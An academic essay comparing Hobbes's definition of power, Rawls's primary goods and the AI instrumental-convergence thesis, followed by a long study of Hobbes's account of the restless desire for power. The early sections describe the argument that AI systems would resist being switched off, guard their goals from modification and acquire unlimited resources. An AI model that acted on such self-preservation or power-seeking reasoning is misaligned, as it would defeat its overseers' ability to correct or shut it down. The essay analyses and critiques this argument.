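# Hobbes on power, Rawls on primary goods, and the claim that AI systems with different goals will seek the same means

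## What is being compared, and the form of the argument

Some things are useful for almost any purpose. Money, for example, helps both a person who wants to travel and a person who wants to keep bees. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued something like this about power in *Leviathan* (1651), where he defined a person's power as their present means to obtain some future apparent good. The American philosopher John Rawls made a similar argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) about what he called primary goods, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which he supposed people want whatever else they want. Since 2008 some artificial intelligence researchers have made a similar argument about survival, resources and power in artificial agents. Their claim, usually called instrumental convergence, is that agents with widely different goals have reason to pursue the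 same means.

All three arguments explain how one can predict what an agent will want without knowing its goals. They rely on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. Hardly anyone files a tax return for its own sake, for example. People file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of things they care about. One can therefore predict that a stranger will file without knowing what the stranger cares about. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives this example in a footnote and limits it to humans in contemporary societies. The limit matters because the prediction depends as much on the existence of a tax office as on anything about the taxpayer.

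Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers a doubt about whether this argument works for agents in general. On a view that almost everyone accepts, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. In his example, I have a reason to put up my umbrella if I want to stay dry and the umbrella is sound, but not if it is full of holes or I want to get wet. So if agents could have any goals at all, it seems that they could also have any reasons at all. Sharadin thinks this inference is too quick. He imagines a magic button whose only effect is that whoever presses it immediately achieves one of their goals. Every agent has a reason to press that button. Nothing real works quite like this, but Hobbes, Rawls and the AI researchers each claim that something real comes close.

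### The claim about artificial agents

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives". He listed drives to model and improve themselves, to make their goals explicit, to protect those goals from modification, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a drive he meant a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification lets him hold both that the tendencies are nearly universal and that careful designers could counteract them.

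Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in March 2008, starts from a thin definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. His argument does not depend on what the goal is or how engineers built the system. His favourite example is a chess-playing robot. Suppose it can rewrite its own software. A better algorithm would improve all its future play, so it has a strong reason to look for one. A rewrite that accidentally altered its goal would also last, so it has reason to get clear about what its goal is and then protect it. (Omohundro's illustration is an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them.) The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has reason to resist. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it also has reason to collect them,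 and nothing in the goal of playing chess gives it a reason to avoid hurting others along the way.

Omohundro bases this on the expected utility theorem from economics, which he traces to von Neumann and, later, Aumann. As he states it, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors exploit only the irrationalities they have already found, but Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would look for the rest in advance, at least where the search takes few enough resources.

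The chess robot may not need any of this. An agent with muddled preferences can still satisfy them better when switched on than when switched off. In his short version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) leaves out the theorem and states self-protection as a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none once someone has turned you off, then you should try to stay on. This requires a goal, a fact about the world and some means-end reasoning. Omohundro also writes "should" here, where the 2008 talk had "will".

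Bostrom's paper turned the drives into a thesis, and later critics tend to start from his wording. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, treats it as a leading statement of the idea. According to the thesis, attaining any of several things would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist and doesn't fit tasks such as filing a tax return.

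Bostrom pairs this with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent system might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, one cannot infer benevolence, or any other final goal, from a system's intelligence, and an observer who does not know its goals has to predict its behavior from the means that most goals share.

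He allows two other ways to predict what a system will do. If its designers are competent, one can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it, and if it is a digital copy of a human mind, it may inherit human motives. Convergent reasons are for cases where neither method is available. He thinks these reasons also become a better guide as intelligence rises, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

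The list has five entries: self-preservation, the preservation of final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The argument for self-preservation is that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving. Preserving goals is more basic than survival, at least for software, because a program that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy as long as something with the same goal continues to exist. Better reasoning improves decisions, better technology produces more of what the agent values from the same inputs, and resources are useful because mature technology could convert matter and energy into almost anything.

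Bostrom qualifies nearly every entry on his list. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, or because storing some rarely used part of them takes too many resources. Omohundro had already allowed a few such cases, including an agent that deliberately adopts a taste for revenge to deter attackers. An agent with good advisers may need little intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. An agent may also have sound instrumental reasons to oppose a new technology, as the Luddite weavers did with the mechanized loom. Bostrom disagrees with Omohundro about irrationality, arguing that an agent loses little by holding incoherent beliefs if it expects no one to exploit them through bets, and may save itself some effort. These exceptions are consistent with the thesis, which covers a wide range of goals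 and situations rather than all of them. But they make it a claim about what is usually the case, and such a claim needs some account of what one is counting.

### The parts of the argument

Without the chess and the sand, the argument has five parts, and each can fail while the others stand.

1. The range of ends. "Almost any goal" might mean most of the goals that people actually have, or most of those that a reasonable person could have, or most of those that are logically possible. Hobbes and Rawls write about human beings. Bostrom's range is far wider, though it still has exceptions, and Sharadin is careful to say that one odd goal without the usual reasons would not refute him. A wider range makes for a more striking conclusion, and it also makes it harder to find anything that serves the whole of it.

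2. The means said to serve them all. Hobbes offers power, Rawls a list of goods that social institutions distribute, Bostrom the five entries above. These overlap only in part. Bostrom's agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change. Rawls, in Sharadin's summary, has in mind people who exercise an ability to have, revise and pursue their goals, and for whom the freedom to change their minds is worth having.

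3. The measure of more and less. To say that agents seek more of something, one must be able to tell more from less. With money this is easy. It is much less easy to compare a life that has more liberty and less income with one that has the reverse, or a machine that has more energy with one that has more time, and if the right exchange rate depends on the agent's goals, then knowledge of those goals has crept back in.

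4. The step from "useful" to "pursued". That a thing would help does not yet mean that anyone will go after it. The agent has to notice, the price has to be worth paying, and nothing else that the agent cares about may forbid it. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument so that it ends before this step: acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal of a superintelligent agent, whatever promotes an agent's goal gives it an instrumental reason, and so almost any such agent has a reason to acquire them. (His objection, which concerns what it takes to "promote" a goal, is to the first of these premises.) A reason is something that other reasons can outweigh. Omohundro's move between "should" and "will" passes over the gap, and Bostrom's "likely" covers it with a probability that he does not estimate. Rawls is in a different position, since he is describing what parties to an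 imagined agreement would want and is not forecasting anyone's behaviour.

5. The amount, and what limits it. A reason to have some of a thing is not a reason to have as much as possible. Nobody would lose sleep over a machine that wanted enough electricity to finish its game. Bostrom's worry concerns the acquisition of *unlimited* physical resources, and for that he needs an argument that the next unit stays worth its cost. Rivals, expense, a common authority or the agent's other goals might each call a halt.

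### Who has drawn the comparison

Sharadin gives five earlier uses of the idea that some reasons hold whatever one's goals are. Immanuel Kant, on one common reading, argued that creatures of limited strength and intelligence will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. Rawls's primary goods are the second example. Christine Korsgaard argues that any rational agent has reason to value its own capacity for having goals, and she bases a case for morality on that. Mark Schroeder holds that all practical reasons depend on what would promote the agent's goals. That seems to leave no room for moral reasons, which are supposed to bind everyone, so he points out that some actions could promote anyone's goals. Epistemic instrumentalists say that we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps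 with nearly any project.

Sharadin notices that these uses are all hopeful. In each, the conclusion is that agents have reason to do something most of us would independently call good, such as helping, cooperating or believing the truth. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent agent would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself, which might include us. Sharadin attributes the difference to the agents' goals. The hopeful conclusions may hold for human beings, whose goals resemble one another, but we have no right to assume the same of machines.

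Hobbes is not among the five, and his account raises a problem for this division. His agents are ordinary people with ordinary human goals, but in the state of nature, where they have no common authority over them, their pursuit of power helps bring them to war. If Hobbes is even roughly right, a frightening result requires neither alien goals nor superhuman strength. His agents fear each other even though they have the same limits that give Kant's agents a reason to help each other. That would be a reason to examine the circumstances in which agents pursue a shared means, particularly whether one agent's gain is another's loss and whether anyone can enforce an agreement. Sharadin comes close to this point in a footnote, where he cites Rawls and adds that good outcomes may depend on the right political institutions.

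None of this means that the AI researchers took the argument from Hobbes or Rawls. *The Superintelligent Will* names neither of them in its text or references. In defence of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom discusses David Hume, on whether belief alone can move anyone to act, and Derek Parfit, on a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Omohundro's talk does not mention Hobbes or Rawls either, though it lasted only ten minutes. These omissions do not rule out influence, and Bostrom, as an Oxford philosopher, very probably knew Rawls's work. But for convergence he cites Omohundro, whose talk draws on economics and game theory, with references to von Neumann, Aumann and a suggestion from Carl Shulman about commitment and revenge.

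## Hobbes's definition of power as a means to any future good

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes has a practical reason for wanting to predict people without knowing their goals. A ruler can know only a few of his subjects personally but must still judge how the rest will behave. In the Introduction, Hobbes advises looking inward. Everyone desires, fears and hopes, so a person who notices what they do when they hope or fear, and on what grounds, will know how other people think and feel on similar occasions. But what people desire, fear or hope for varies with constitution and upbringing, and they hide it so well that only someone who "searcheth hearts" could read it.

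Hobbes says the only way to demonstrate a doctrine of this kind is for readers to check whether they find the same in themselves. He also warns that anyone who interprets other people's actions without comparing them with their own is deciphering without a key. If this method works, it is because the ruler and the ruled are the same kind of creature.

### Good, without a highest good

In chapter 6 Hobbes says that people call whatever they desire good and whatever they hate evil. A sovereign, or an arbitrator the parties have agreed on, can set a common rule of good and evil, but nothing in the objects themselves supplies one. Desires vary, he argues, because the body changes continually. The same thing does not always provoke the same appetite even in one person, and it is even less likely that everyone will want almost any one thing. He makes an exception for a few inborn appetites, such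 as hunger.

Hobbes counts means as goods too, and uses the Latin word *utile* for what is good as a means rather than as the end desired. In chapter 3 of *Leviathan*, he describes how people find such means. A person who desires something thinks of a means that has produced something similar before, then of a means to that means, and so on until they reach something they can do now.

At the start of chapter 11, Hobbes denies that this life contains a greatest good, or utmost aim, in which a satisfied mind could rest, as older moral philosophers had written. He says that a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses and imagination had stopped. Happiness, which he calls felicity, is a continual progress of desire from one object to another, and getting the first object is only the way to the next. People therefore want to secure the way to whatever they will desire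 later, not merely to enjoy something once.

Hobbes's denial of a highest good makes it harder to say which means are useful. If there were a highest good, such as philosophical contemplation, one could work out which things are useful by studying what it requires, and a person who had all of them would need nothing else. Without a highest good, one cannot do this, and people do not even know their own future ends. A woman of thirty who provides for herself at sixty knows that she will want things, but not which things. Hobbes does not put it this way, but his remark about securing the way of future desire seems to imply it. If something will serve many possible wants, she has reason to get it now, and an observer who knows nothing of her plans can predict that she will try.

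Seeking power as a means to any future good requires thinking ahead, in a way that Hobbes does not believe every creature with desires can. In chapter 3 he distinguishes looking for the causes of an effect one wants, which animals also do, from imagining a thing and asking what effects it could produce, "what we can do with it when we have it". He has seen signs of the second only in human beings, and he connects it with curiosity. A dog that wants food can look for a way to get it, but a person who wants money before knowing what to buy must have thought about what money could do. Hobbes does not bring this passage into his discussion of power, but it bears on whether a creature will pursue something because it is useful for many ends. If he is right about animals, a creature can be quite good at reaching its goals without ever looking for all-purpose means.

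### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition opens chapter 10. A person's power, "to take it universally", is "his present means to obtain some future apparent good".

"Present means" are those a person has now. The strength someone had at twenty is not power at seventy. An expected inheritance is not power either, but if lenders will advance money on it, that credit is power. Means also differ from the good they lead to, as a loaf in the cupboard differs from the pleasure of eating it.

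The good in Hobbes's definition is a future one, and he says in chapter 3 that only the present exists in nature. The future, he says, is a fiction that the mind constructs by expecting present actions to have the results that past ones did. Anyone who values power is therefore relying on a forecast. People with more experience forecast better, though never with certainty.

Hobbes has already explained "apparent good" at the end of chapter 6. A person deliberating foresees a chain of consequences but can very seldom see to the end of it. If the good outweighs the evil as far as they can see, the whole chain is an apparent good. A gambler's credit is a means to an evening at the tables, which looks good to him, so it is part of his power even if the evening ruins him. Hobbes therefore doesn't have to judge anyone's ends. But "apparent" qualifies only the good, and the means must be real. Someone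 who merely supposes himself powerful, because it is pleasant to think so, has what Hobbes calls vainglory. Hobbes says the name is apt because well-grounded confidence leads people to attempt things and the mere supposition of power does not.

The word "some" in Hobbes's definition matters most for the comparison with the AI claim, because a means to some good need not be a means to most goods. A key that fits one door is a present means to whatever lies behind it, so the key counts as power under the definition. If everyone's ends required different tools, everyone would still want power, but only in the trivial sense that everyone wants the means to their own ends. In *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, the philosopher Sandra Field (2014) discusses a related complaint by the political theorist Barry Hindess: goods are so varied that the means to them must be varied too, so Hobbes should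 not write as if power were one uniform and comparable thing. The definition alone does not answer this complaint. Answering it requires looking at what Hobbes counts as power.

### Natural and instrumental powers

Hobbes defines natural power as "the eminence of the faculties of body, or mind", so ordinary strength does not qualify. He lists extraordinary strength, good looks, prudence, arts, eloquence, liberality and nobility. Nobility looks out of place here, and he soon adds that it is power only in states that give nobles privileges. People acquire instrumental powers through natural powers or fortune, and use them to acquire more. His examples are riches, reputation, friends and good luck, which he calls the secret working of God.

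Most of these are useful for many more purposes than a key. Prudence, the foresight that comes from experience, helps with many kinds of plans, but it has limits. Hobbes says a plain farmer is more prudent about his own household than a privy counsellor is about another man's affairs. In chapter 8 he calls riches, knowledge and honour "but several sorts of power", so the desire for any of them reduces to the desire for power.

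Hobbes admits in the same chapter that some people have no great passion for any of these things. He thinks such a person may be inoffensive but can have neither much imagination nor much judgement, because thoughts serve the desires as "scouts and spies", looking for ways to get what is desired, and weak desires prompt little of this searching. Hobbes therefore holds that people want power to different degrees, and he uses these differences to explain why some are cleverer than others.

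Power tends to grow because instrumental powers are means to further power. Hobbes compares it to fame, which increases as it proceeds, and to heavy bodies, which gather speed as they move. Fame is the better comparison because most of his examples of growth depend on how other people react. Success gives a person a reputation for wisdom or good fortune, which makes others fear or rely on them. When people who already have power are friendly, they win affection, which gives them more power.

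Field explains that allegiance is both a power and a sign of power, so a person who visibly has many followers attracts more, some hoping for favours and others afraid of annoying that person. She points out that this can also work in reverse, because a follower who suspects that the others are about to leave has a good reason to leave first.

Not every addition increases a person's power. Hobbes says that riches joined with liberality are power because they procure friends and servants, but that without liberality they are not, because they offer no defence and expose their owner to envy, "as a prey". Taken literally, his definition would count even a miser's gold as power, since it can buy bread, and bread is a future apparent good. Field infers that Hobbes counts riches as power for the loyalty they attract, not for what they can buy directly, since a buyer needs no generosity to make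 a purchase. If that is right, Hobbes's conception of power in chapter 10 is narrower than his own definition and closer to an all-purpose means.

### The power of many people united

Hobbes writes that the greatest human power combines the powers of most men, united by consent in one person, "natural or civil". (A civil person is a body, such as a state, that acts as one.) In a commonwealth, the use of all these powers depends on that person's will, while in a faction or a league of factions it depends on the wills of the separate members. Field notes that the Latin edition of 1668 ranks the commonwealth first and the looser federation second.

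The rest of Hobbes's list follows fairly easily from this definition. Having servants or friends is power, because they are "strengths united". A reputation for power is power, because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to give it. Any quality that makes many people love or fear its owner is also power, as is the reputation for having such a quality. Eloquence counts because it looks like prudence. Good looks count because people take them as a sign of something good, which recommends a person to strangers. A man's false belief in his own strength is mere vainglory, but he can gain followers if his neighbours believe it.

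Hobbes calls the sciences small powers because few people have them, and only those who have largely acquired them can recognize them. Fortification and the making of weapons count for more, although they come from mathematics, because people see the craftsman who produces them and give him the credit. Hobbes compares this to mistaking the midwife for the mother.

Field uses this to reply to Hindess. She argues that people who give allegiance serve another person's ends over a long period, whatever those ends turn out to be, in the hope of gaining favour. Allegiance is therefore close to a general means. Other people are about as close to an all-purpose tool as anything in Hobbes's world, since one can win them over first and decide later what to ask of them. Field grants that this generality is imperfect, since friends who are lawyers, for example, do not help in a street fight. But she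 thinks this matters mainly for specific short-term ends, and much less for the lasting aim of living securely and being able to pursue whatever one comes to want.

That seems to me a fair reading of chapter 10, but it answers the objection partly by narrowing the range of ends. Security and the freedom to pursue later desires are very common aims, but a person could lack them. Someone whose only project ends in a few days would have much less use for a loyal following.

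### Power as a comparison

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes had defined power relative to rivals. Because one person's power hinders the effects of another's, he argued, power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers destroy each other. Field illustrates this with two people racing for an apple. Only the faster runner has an effective capacity to get it, however fast the other is. If power is this kind of excess, people cannot all gain it over one another at once.

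Field also shows that Hobbes does not always use the word this way. Elsewhere in *The Elements of Law* he uses "power" for the faculties themselves, and he describes people as equal in power, though under the stricter definition equals would have none. She concludes that comparison determines what a person's power achieves but is not part of what Hobbes usually means by the word.

The definition in *Leviathan* doesn't mention rivals, but Hobbes compares people elsewhere in the book. Natural powers have to be eminent, and in chapter 8 he remarks that nothing would be prized if all men had all things equally. He also says that a person's worth, like any other price, is what someone would give for the use of that person's power, which depends on the buyer's need and judgement. A good military commander is worth a great deal in war, or when war is near, and much less in peace, while roughly the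 reverse is true of a learned and honest judge. People may rate themselves as highly as they like, but the buyer sets the price. A peace treaty can thus reduce the commander's worth without changing anything about the commander, which makes worth an awkward basis for ranking people by how much power they have.

Another person's power may reduce one's own or add to it, depending on whether the two are competing or working together. One runner's speed makes the other's useless in the race for the apple. But a prince who cannot command troops has more reason to pay a commander who can, and hiring one makes the prince stronger.

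### Field's case that the concept changed

Field thinks these differences between the books show that Hobbes changed his mind. In *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive* (1642), she argues, power properly speaking is a person's natural faculties. Riches, authority and friends appear as further powers, but they matter only as products or signs of those faculties. When Hobbes argues in those books that people are roughly equal in power, he compares their strength, wit and knowledge and leaves out their friends. In *De Cive* he says that association with others gives nobody more reason to glory, since a man is worth what he can do without relying on anyone else.

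On Field's reading, by 1651 Hobbes judges a power by what it can bring about, wherever it came from. She contrasts his 1640 view that riches deserve honour as signs of the power that acquired them with his view in *Leviathan* that riches are power because they procure friends and servants. Similarly, noble birth first deserved honour as a sign of the ancestors' power, and later because the well-born can more easily get help. Field finds the same view of power in Hobbes's account of the state. A sovereign whom people have set up by agreement has no overwhelming strength of his own. Soldiers, guards and judges carry out his orders because each expects the others to do so, and this network of expectations is as real a power as a conqueror's army.

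Most scholars have seen no such change. Field names only three earlier commentators who did, and the well-known interpreter C. B. Macpherson explicitly denied it. The sceptics have some support in the texts. Hobbes already lists riches, authority and friendship as powers in 1640, so Field has to argue that he does not call them powers in the full sense. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes still says that covetousness of great riches is honourable as a sign of the power to obtain them, which is the older style of reasoning. I still think the paired examples are good evidence of a shift in emphasis, because in each pair the subject stays the same and the reason changes.

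Field goes too far, however, when she says that in *Leviathan* all power is socially constituted. She argues that nobody can exercise an ability among other people unless those people at least refrain from interfering. This shows that others could take the power away, but not that the power consists in anything they do or think. For example, a tall man alone in an orchard has a present means to obtain an apple, whatever other people think of him.

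### Where the definition fits artificial agents, and where the examples do not

Only the words "of a man" restrict the definition to human beings. If a machine's "good" is whatever it pursues, then Omohundro's chess-playing robot has power in Hobbes's sense as long as it has electricity and a working processor. Its strange goal would not matter, since Hobbes counts anything that someone desires as a good.

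Hobbes's examples of power are much harder to apply to AI than his definition is. Beauty, eloquence and a good name are useful because of how people respond to them, and the powerful attract followers because people need protection. The resources in Bostrom's argument are matter and energy. The nearest equivalent in Hobbes is other people, who have their own wants and may change sides. Someone who depends on them has reason to be generous and affable, and also to make them afraid. An artificial agent that needed human help would have some of the same reasons, but one that could get everything it wanted from matter and energy would not, though it would still have a use for power as Hobbes defines it.

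Hobbes's claim about power also rests on different evidence from the claim about AI systems. Hobbes does not specify what people desire, but he takes the passions to be the same in everyone, and he asks readers to confirm his account by examining themselves. Readers can confirm a claim about a machine this way only if its passions resemble theirs. Otherwise, the case for expecting it to seek power has to rest on the usefulness of the means and on a separate reason to think the machine would notice and pursue them.

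## Why Hobbes thinks the desire for power does not end

Hobbes defines power as a means to future goods, which explains why people want some power but not why someone who already has some should want more. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he says that human beings in general are inclined to "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". On its own, the sentence reads like a remark about greed.

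In the next sentence, Hobbes gives a different reason, which is that a man "cannot assure the power and means to live well, which he hath present" without acquiring more. He says the cause is "not always" that a man hopes for a more intense delight than he has already had, or that he cannot be content with a moderate power, so he allows that some people are greedy. But someone who wants only to keep what they have ends up doing much the same things. A farmer satisfied with ten acres may want an eleventh because he is afraid of losing the ten.

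Hobbes supports this argument from insecurity with the example of kings. Kings have a great deal of power, but it does not bring them rest, because they still work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. He adds that once a king has done this, a new desire follows, such as for fame from new conquests, for ease and sensual pleasure, or for admiration of his skill in some art.

Hobbes allows that a king can sometimes finish securing his power, and a king who then turns to a life of ease is not obviously seeking more. His desires keep moving on to new objects, but that alone does not require more power. A king who tires of hawking and takes up music can probably manage on his present income, and he needs more power only if someone threatens that income.

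### How chapter 13 explains the insecurity

In Chapter 13, Hobbes describes people with no common power over them, and begins by arguing that they are roughly equal. Some are stronger than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. He claims that minds are more equal still, since prudence comes from experience, and people who attend equally to something for the same time gain equal experience of it. He offers as proof, partly as a joke, that nearly everyone is content with their own wisdom, which he calls the best sign that it has been shared out equally. Hobbes doesn't need this claim about minds for his argument, which requires only that nobody is strong enough to safely ignore everybody else.

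Hobbes argues that people of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something that they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. If someone plants a field and builds a good house, others will probably join forces to take the crop, and perhaps the owner's life or liberty. The invader then faces the same danger from the next invader.

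People who understand this come to distrust one another, and Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable response is "anticipation", which means mastering as many other people as one can, by force or trickery, until no other power is great enough to be a danger. A person can stop at that point, but how much power they need to reach it depends on how strong the others are.

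Hobbes adds that some people take pleasure in contemplating their own power in conquest, which they pursue "farther than their security requires". Others would otherwise be glad to live at ease "within modest bounds", but they would not survive for long if they only defended themselves and never increased their power by invasion. Hobbes concludes that they ought to be allowed to extend their dominion, since their preservation depends on it.

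If Hobbes is right, we cannot infer people's motives from their conquests. When two lords each seize a neighbouring valley, one may enjoy conquest while the other would have been content with what he had. Even if few lords enjoy conquest, a contented lord has reason to arm as soon as he cannot rule out that his neighbour is one of them. Hobbes does not say how many such lords his argument requires, and his modern interpreters disagree about whether it requires any.

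The last cause of conflict is glory, the joy a person feels in imagining their own power and ability. Hobbes says everyone wants their companions to value them as highly as they value themselves. A person who feels slighted will try to harm the offender, both to make the offender value them more and to set an example for everyone else. Where no common power keeps the peace, people will do this even to the point of destroying each other. Competition makes people invade for gain and diffidence makes them invade for safety, but glory makes them fight over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion.

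Hobbes calls this condition a war of every man against every man. He counts as war any period in which people are known to be willing to fight, even when they are not fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. He expects readers to doubt him, so he asks them to consider their own habits. They lock their doors at night and their chests even inside the house, although they know that armed officers enforce the law.

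Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, counts Hobbes's three separate causes of war as a strength. Earlier writers had tended to describe human beings as basically competitive, timid or proud, and Hobbes can accept any of these descriptions and still conclude that war will follow. War comes sooner in a mixed population, because timid people have more to fear when some of their neighbours want gain or glory. Hoekstra also says that Hobbes's premises are meant to hold generally, not universally. That allows for the people in chapter 8 who have no great passion for power, riches, knowledge or honour. They are awkward exceptions if the restless desire in chapter 11 is an appetite that everyone has, but if it comes from insecurity, even they will need some protection from their neighbours.

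### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. Suppose Anne's chance of keeping her holdings is her power divided by the sum of her power and that of her rival, Ben. Anne wants a chance of at least two thirds and has no other use for power. Ben calculates his chance of keeping his own holdings in the same way, and he wants an even chance.

| Anne's power | Ben's power | Anne's chance |
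|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| 200 | 100 | 2/3 |
| 200 | 200 | 1/2 |
| 400 | 200 | 2/3 |

At first Anne is satisfied and Ben is not, so he doubles his power to 100. To get back to two thirds of their combined power, Anne needs 200, since 200 divided by 300 is two thirds. Ben matches her again, and she needs 400. Without a rival, her original 100 would have been enough, but now she has four times that and is exactly as safe as she was at the beginning.

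Anne's and Ben's chances always add up to one, but the chances they want add up to seven sixths. The race goes on because no pair of numbers can satisfy them both. If Anne would settle for an even chance, it would stop at 100 each. So insecurity alone does not make the pursuit endless. The parties must also want more safety in total than is possible, which seems likely when each may lose their life.

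The same formula shows why Hobbes cares about alliances. If Ben, who still has 50, allies with three friends who have 50 each, together they have 200. Anne, with 100, then has a one-third chance, and she needs 400 to restore it to two thirds. The formula also shows why Hobbes recommends mastering other people rather than just collecting weapons. If Anne conquers Ben while he is weak and can use his power, she has 150 and one fewer rival, and everyone else nearby now has a more powerful neighbour.

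The example leaves out what Anne gives up to gain power and treats power as a single quantity, but it illustrates Hobbes's main claim in chapter 11. Anne never hopes for a greater delight and would be content with moderate power, but her need for more has no fixed limit.

### Is the desire endless by nature?

Many readers have nevertheless taken the restless desire for power to be part of human nature. Robison's *The Appearance of Power in Hobbes' Leviathan* collects several examples. Michael Oakeshott described striving after power as characteristic of the human individual. D. D. Raphael argued that power is the means to satisfy our desires, and that every man therefore naturally desires "power and more power". But it does not follow that people want ever more power, since hungry people want bread as a means to satisfy hunger without wanting ever more of it.

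David Gauthier has a better argument. As Robison reports it, Gauthier pictures Hobbes's human beings as self-maintaining engines that constantly meet new helps and hindrances. Power is the means of success, but no finite amount of power can guarantee it. Uncertainty therefore explains why the desire for power does not end, without assuming that people have a special appetite for power. Gauthier also thinks the effort defeats itself, because people who try to strengthen themselves against being overcome enter a race in which most of them are overcome.

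Leo Strauss thought that Hobbes had conflated two kinds of striving for power. In *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes*, he distinguished a rational kind, which seeks what a person needs to secure what they have, from an irrational kind, which comes from vanity. The rational kind is inherently limited, and someone guided by it would be content with moderate power. Only the irrational kind is infinite, and Robison quotes Strauss's conclusion that it is "the natural appetite of man as man".

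Strauss's division fits chapter 13 quite well, where Hobbes contrasts people who enjoy conquest with people who would "otherwise" be glad to live modestly. It fits chapter 11 badly, because there even a person who could be content with moderate power has to acquire more, so a rational desire for security can also go on without limit. Strauss could reply that this happens only because there are irrational people. Hobbes's word "otherwise" gives this reply some support, since it suggests that the modest would have stayed where they were if there had been no conquerors. Even so, vanity would then be the reason the modest are in danger, not their motive or everyone's natural appetite.

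### Does the argument depend on a competitive society?

C. B. Macpherson denied that Hobbes had described human nature. In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), he argued that the premise that every man's power, in the words Robison quotes, "is opposed by the power of others" describes a particular kind of society. In a village where custom settles which family farms which land, people with moderate desires can live moderately. In a market society, where labour is for sale and anyone may try to gain control of other people's powers, they must compete or lose what they have. Macpherson concluded that Hobbes had imagined the inhabitants of a market society without law. He also thought that they would want a sovereign because it would let them go on invading each other, a spoint that Odzuck quotes with some sympathy in *War by Other Means?*.

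Some of Hobbes's language supports this, particularly his remark in chapter 10 that a man's worth is his price. But his examples in chapter 13 do not depend on markets. They include invaders who seize a farmer's crop and kings who point guns at each other across a frontier, and the Latin edition adds Cain and Abel. Hobbes's other evidence, the peoples of America, is much weaker. Hoekstra traces his list of what life without government lacks, such as navigation, arts and letters, to a formula that Europeans had used for a century after Columbus to describe peoples they considered uncivilized.

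Hobbes could also reply that Macpherson's villagers already have a common power of some kind, because if custom protects each family's land, something stops people from taking it. Macpherson's point holds better for people who live under a government. Whether they must go on acquiring more to keep what they have depends a great deal on how their society distributes land, work and protection. Chapter 11 is meant to cover them too, since its kings have laws and subjects, but Hobbes gives no argument there that every peaceful society must be competitive.

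### Game-theoretic versions

Since the 1960s philosophers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask whether Hobbes's premises lead to war. Many began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. As Schaefer and Sohn note in *Unravelling into war* (2021), Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the "classical example" of this game in *A Theory of Justice*. Gauthier also saw it as a prisoner's dilemma in 1969, and compared Hobbes's problem to international disarmament.

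The main objection to reading Hobbes's argument as a prisoner's dilemma is that this leaves out modest people. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person would attack a neighbour even if they were certain the neighbour would remain peaceful. Hobbes's modest people attack only because they cannot be certain of this.

Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton used a repeated version of the game, in which people who attack today may suffer for it tomorrow. Repetition makes cooperation easier to explain, but it makes war harder to explain. Schaefer and Sohn point out that if everyone knows which round is the last, no one has a reason to cooperate in that round, so no one has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the game has no known end and people care enough about the future, almost any pattern of war or peace can be stable, so the model no longer predicts either. Hampton explained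 the fighting by supposing that some people are too short-sighted to see that the game will continue. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes presents striking first as reasonable, not as a foolish mistake.

Hoekstra doubts that the repeated game fits the situation Hobbes describes. People can learn to cooperate by taking small risks with each other and seeing what happens, but this is difficult when the first encounter may kill one of them. Killing a dangerous neighbour also removes that neighbour from all later rounds.

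In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Michael Moehler proposed a game in which everyone prefers peace as long as the others keep it. People fight only because they lack assurance that the others will. The game captures the distrust Hobbes describes, but Schaefer and Sohn object that universal peace is also a stable outcome, so Moehler has not shown that war must follow. He also leaves out people who enjoy conquest, though Hobbes plainly says they exist.

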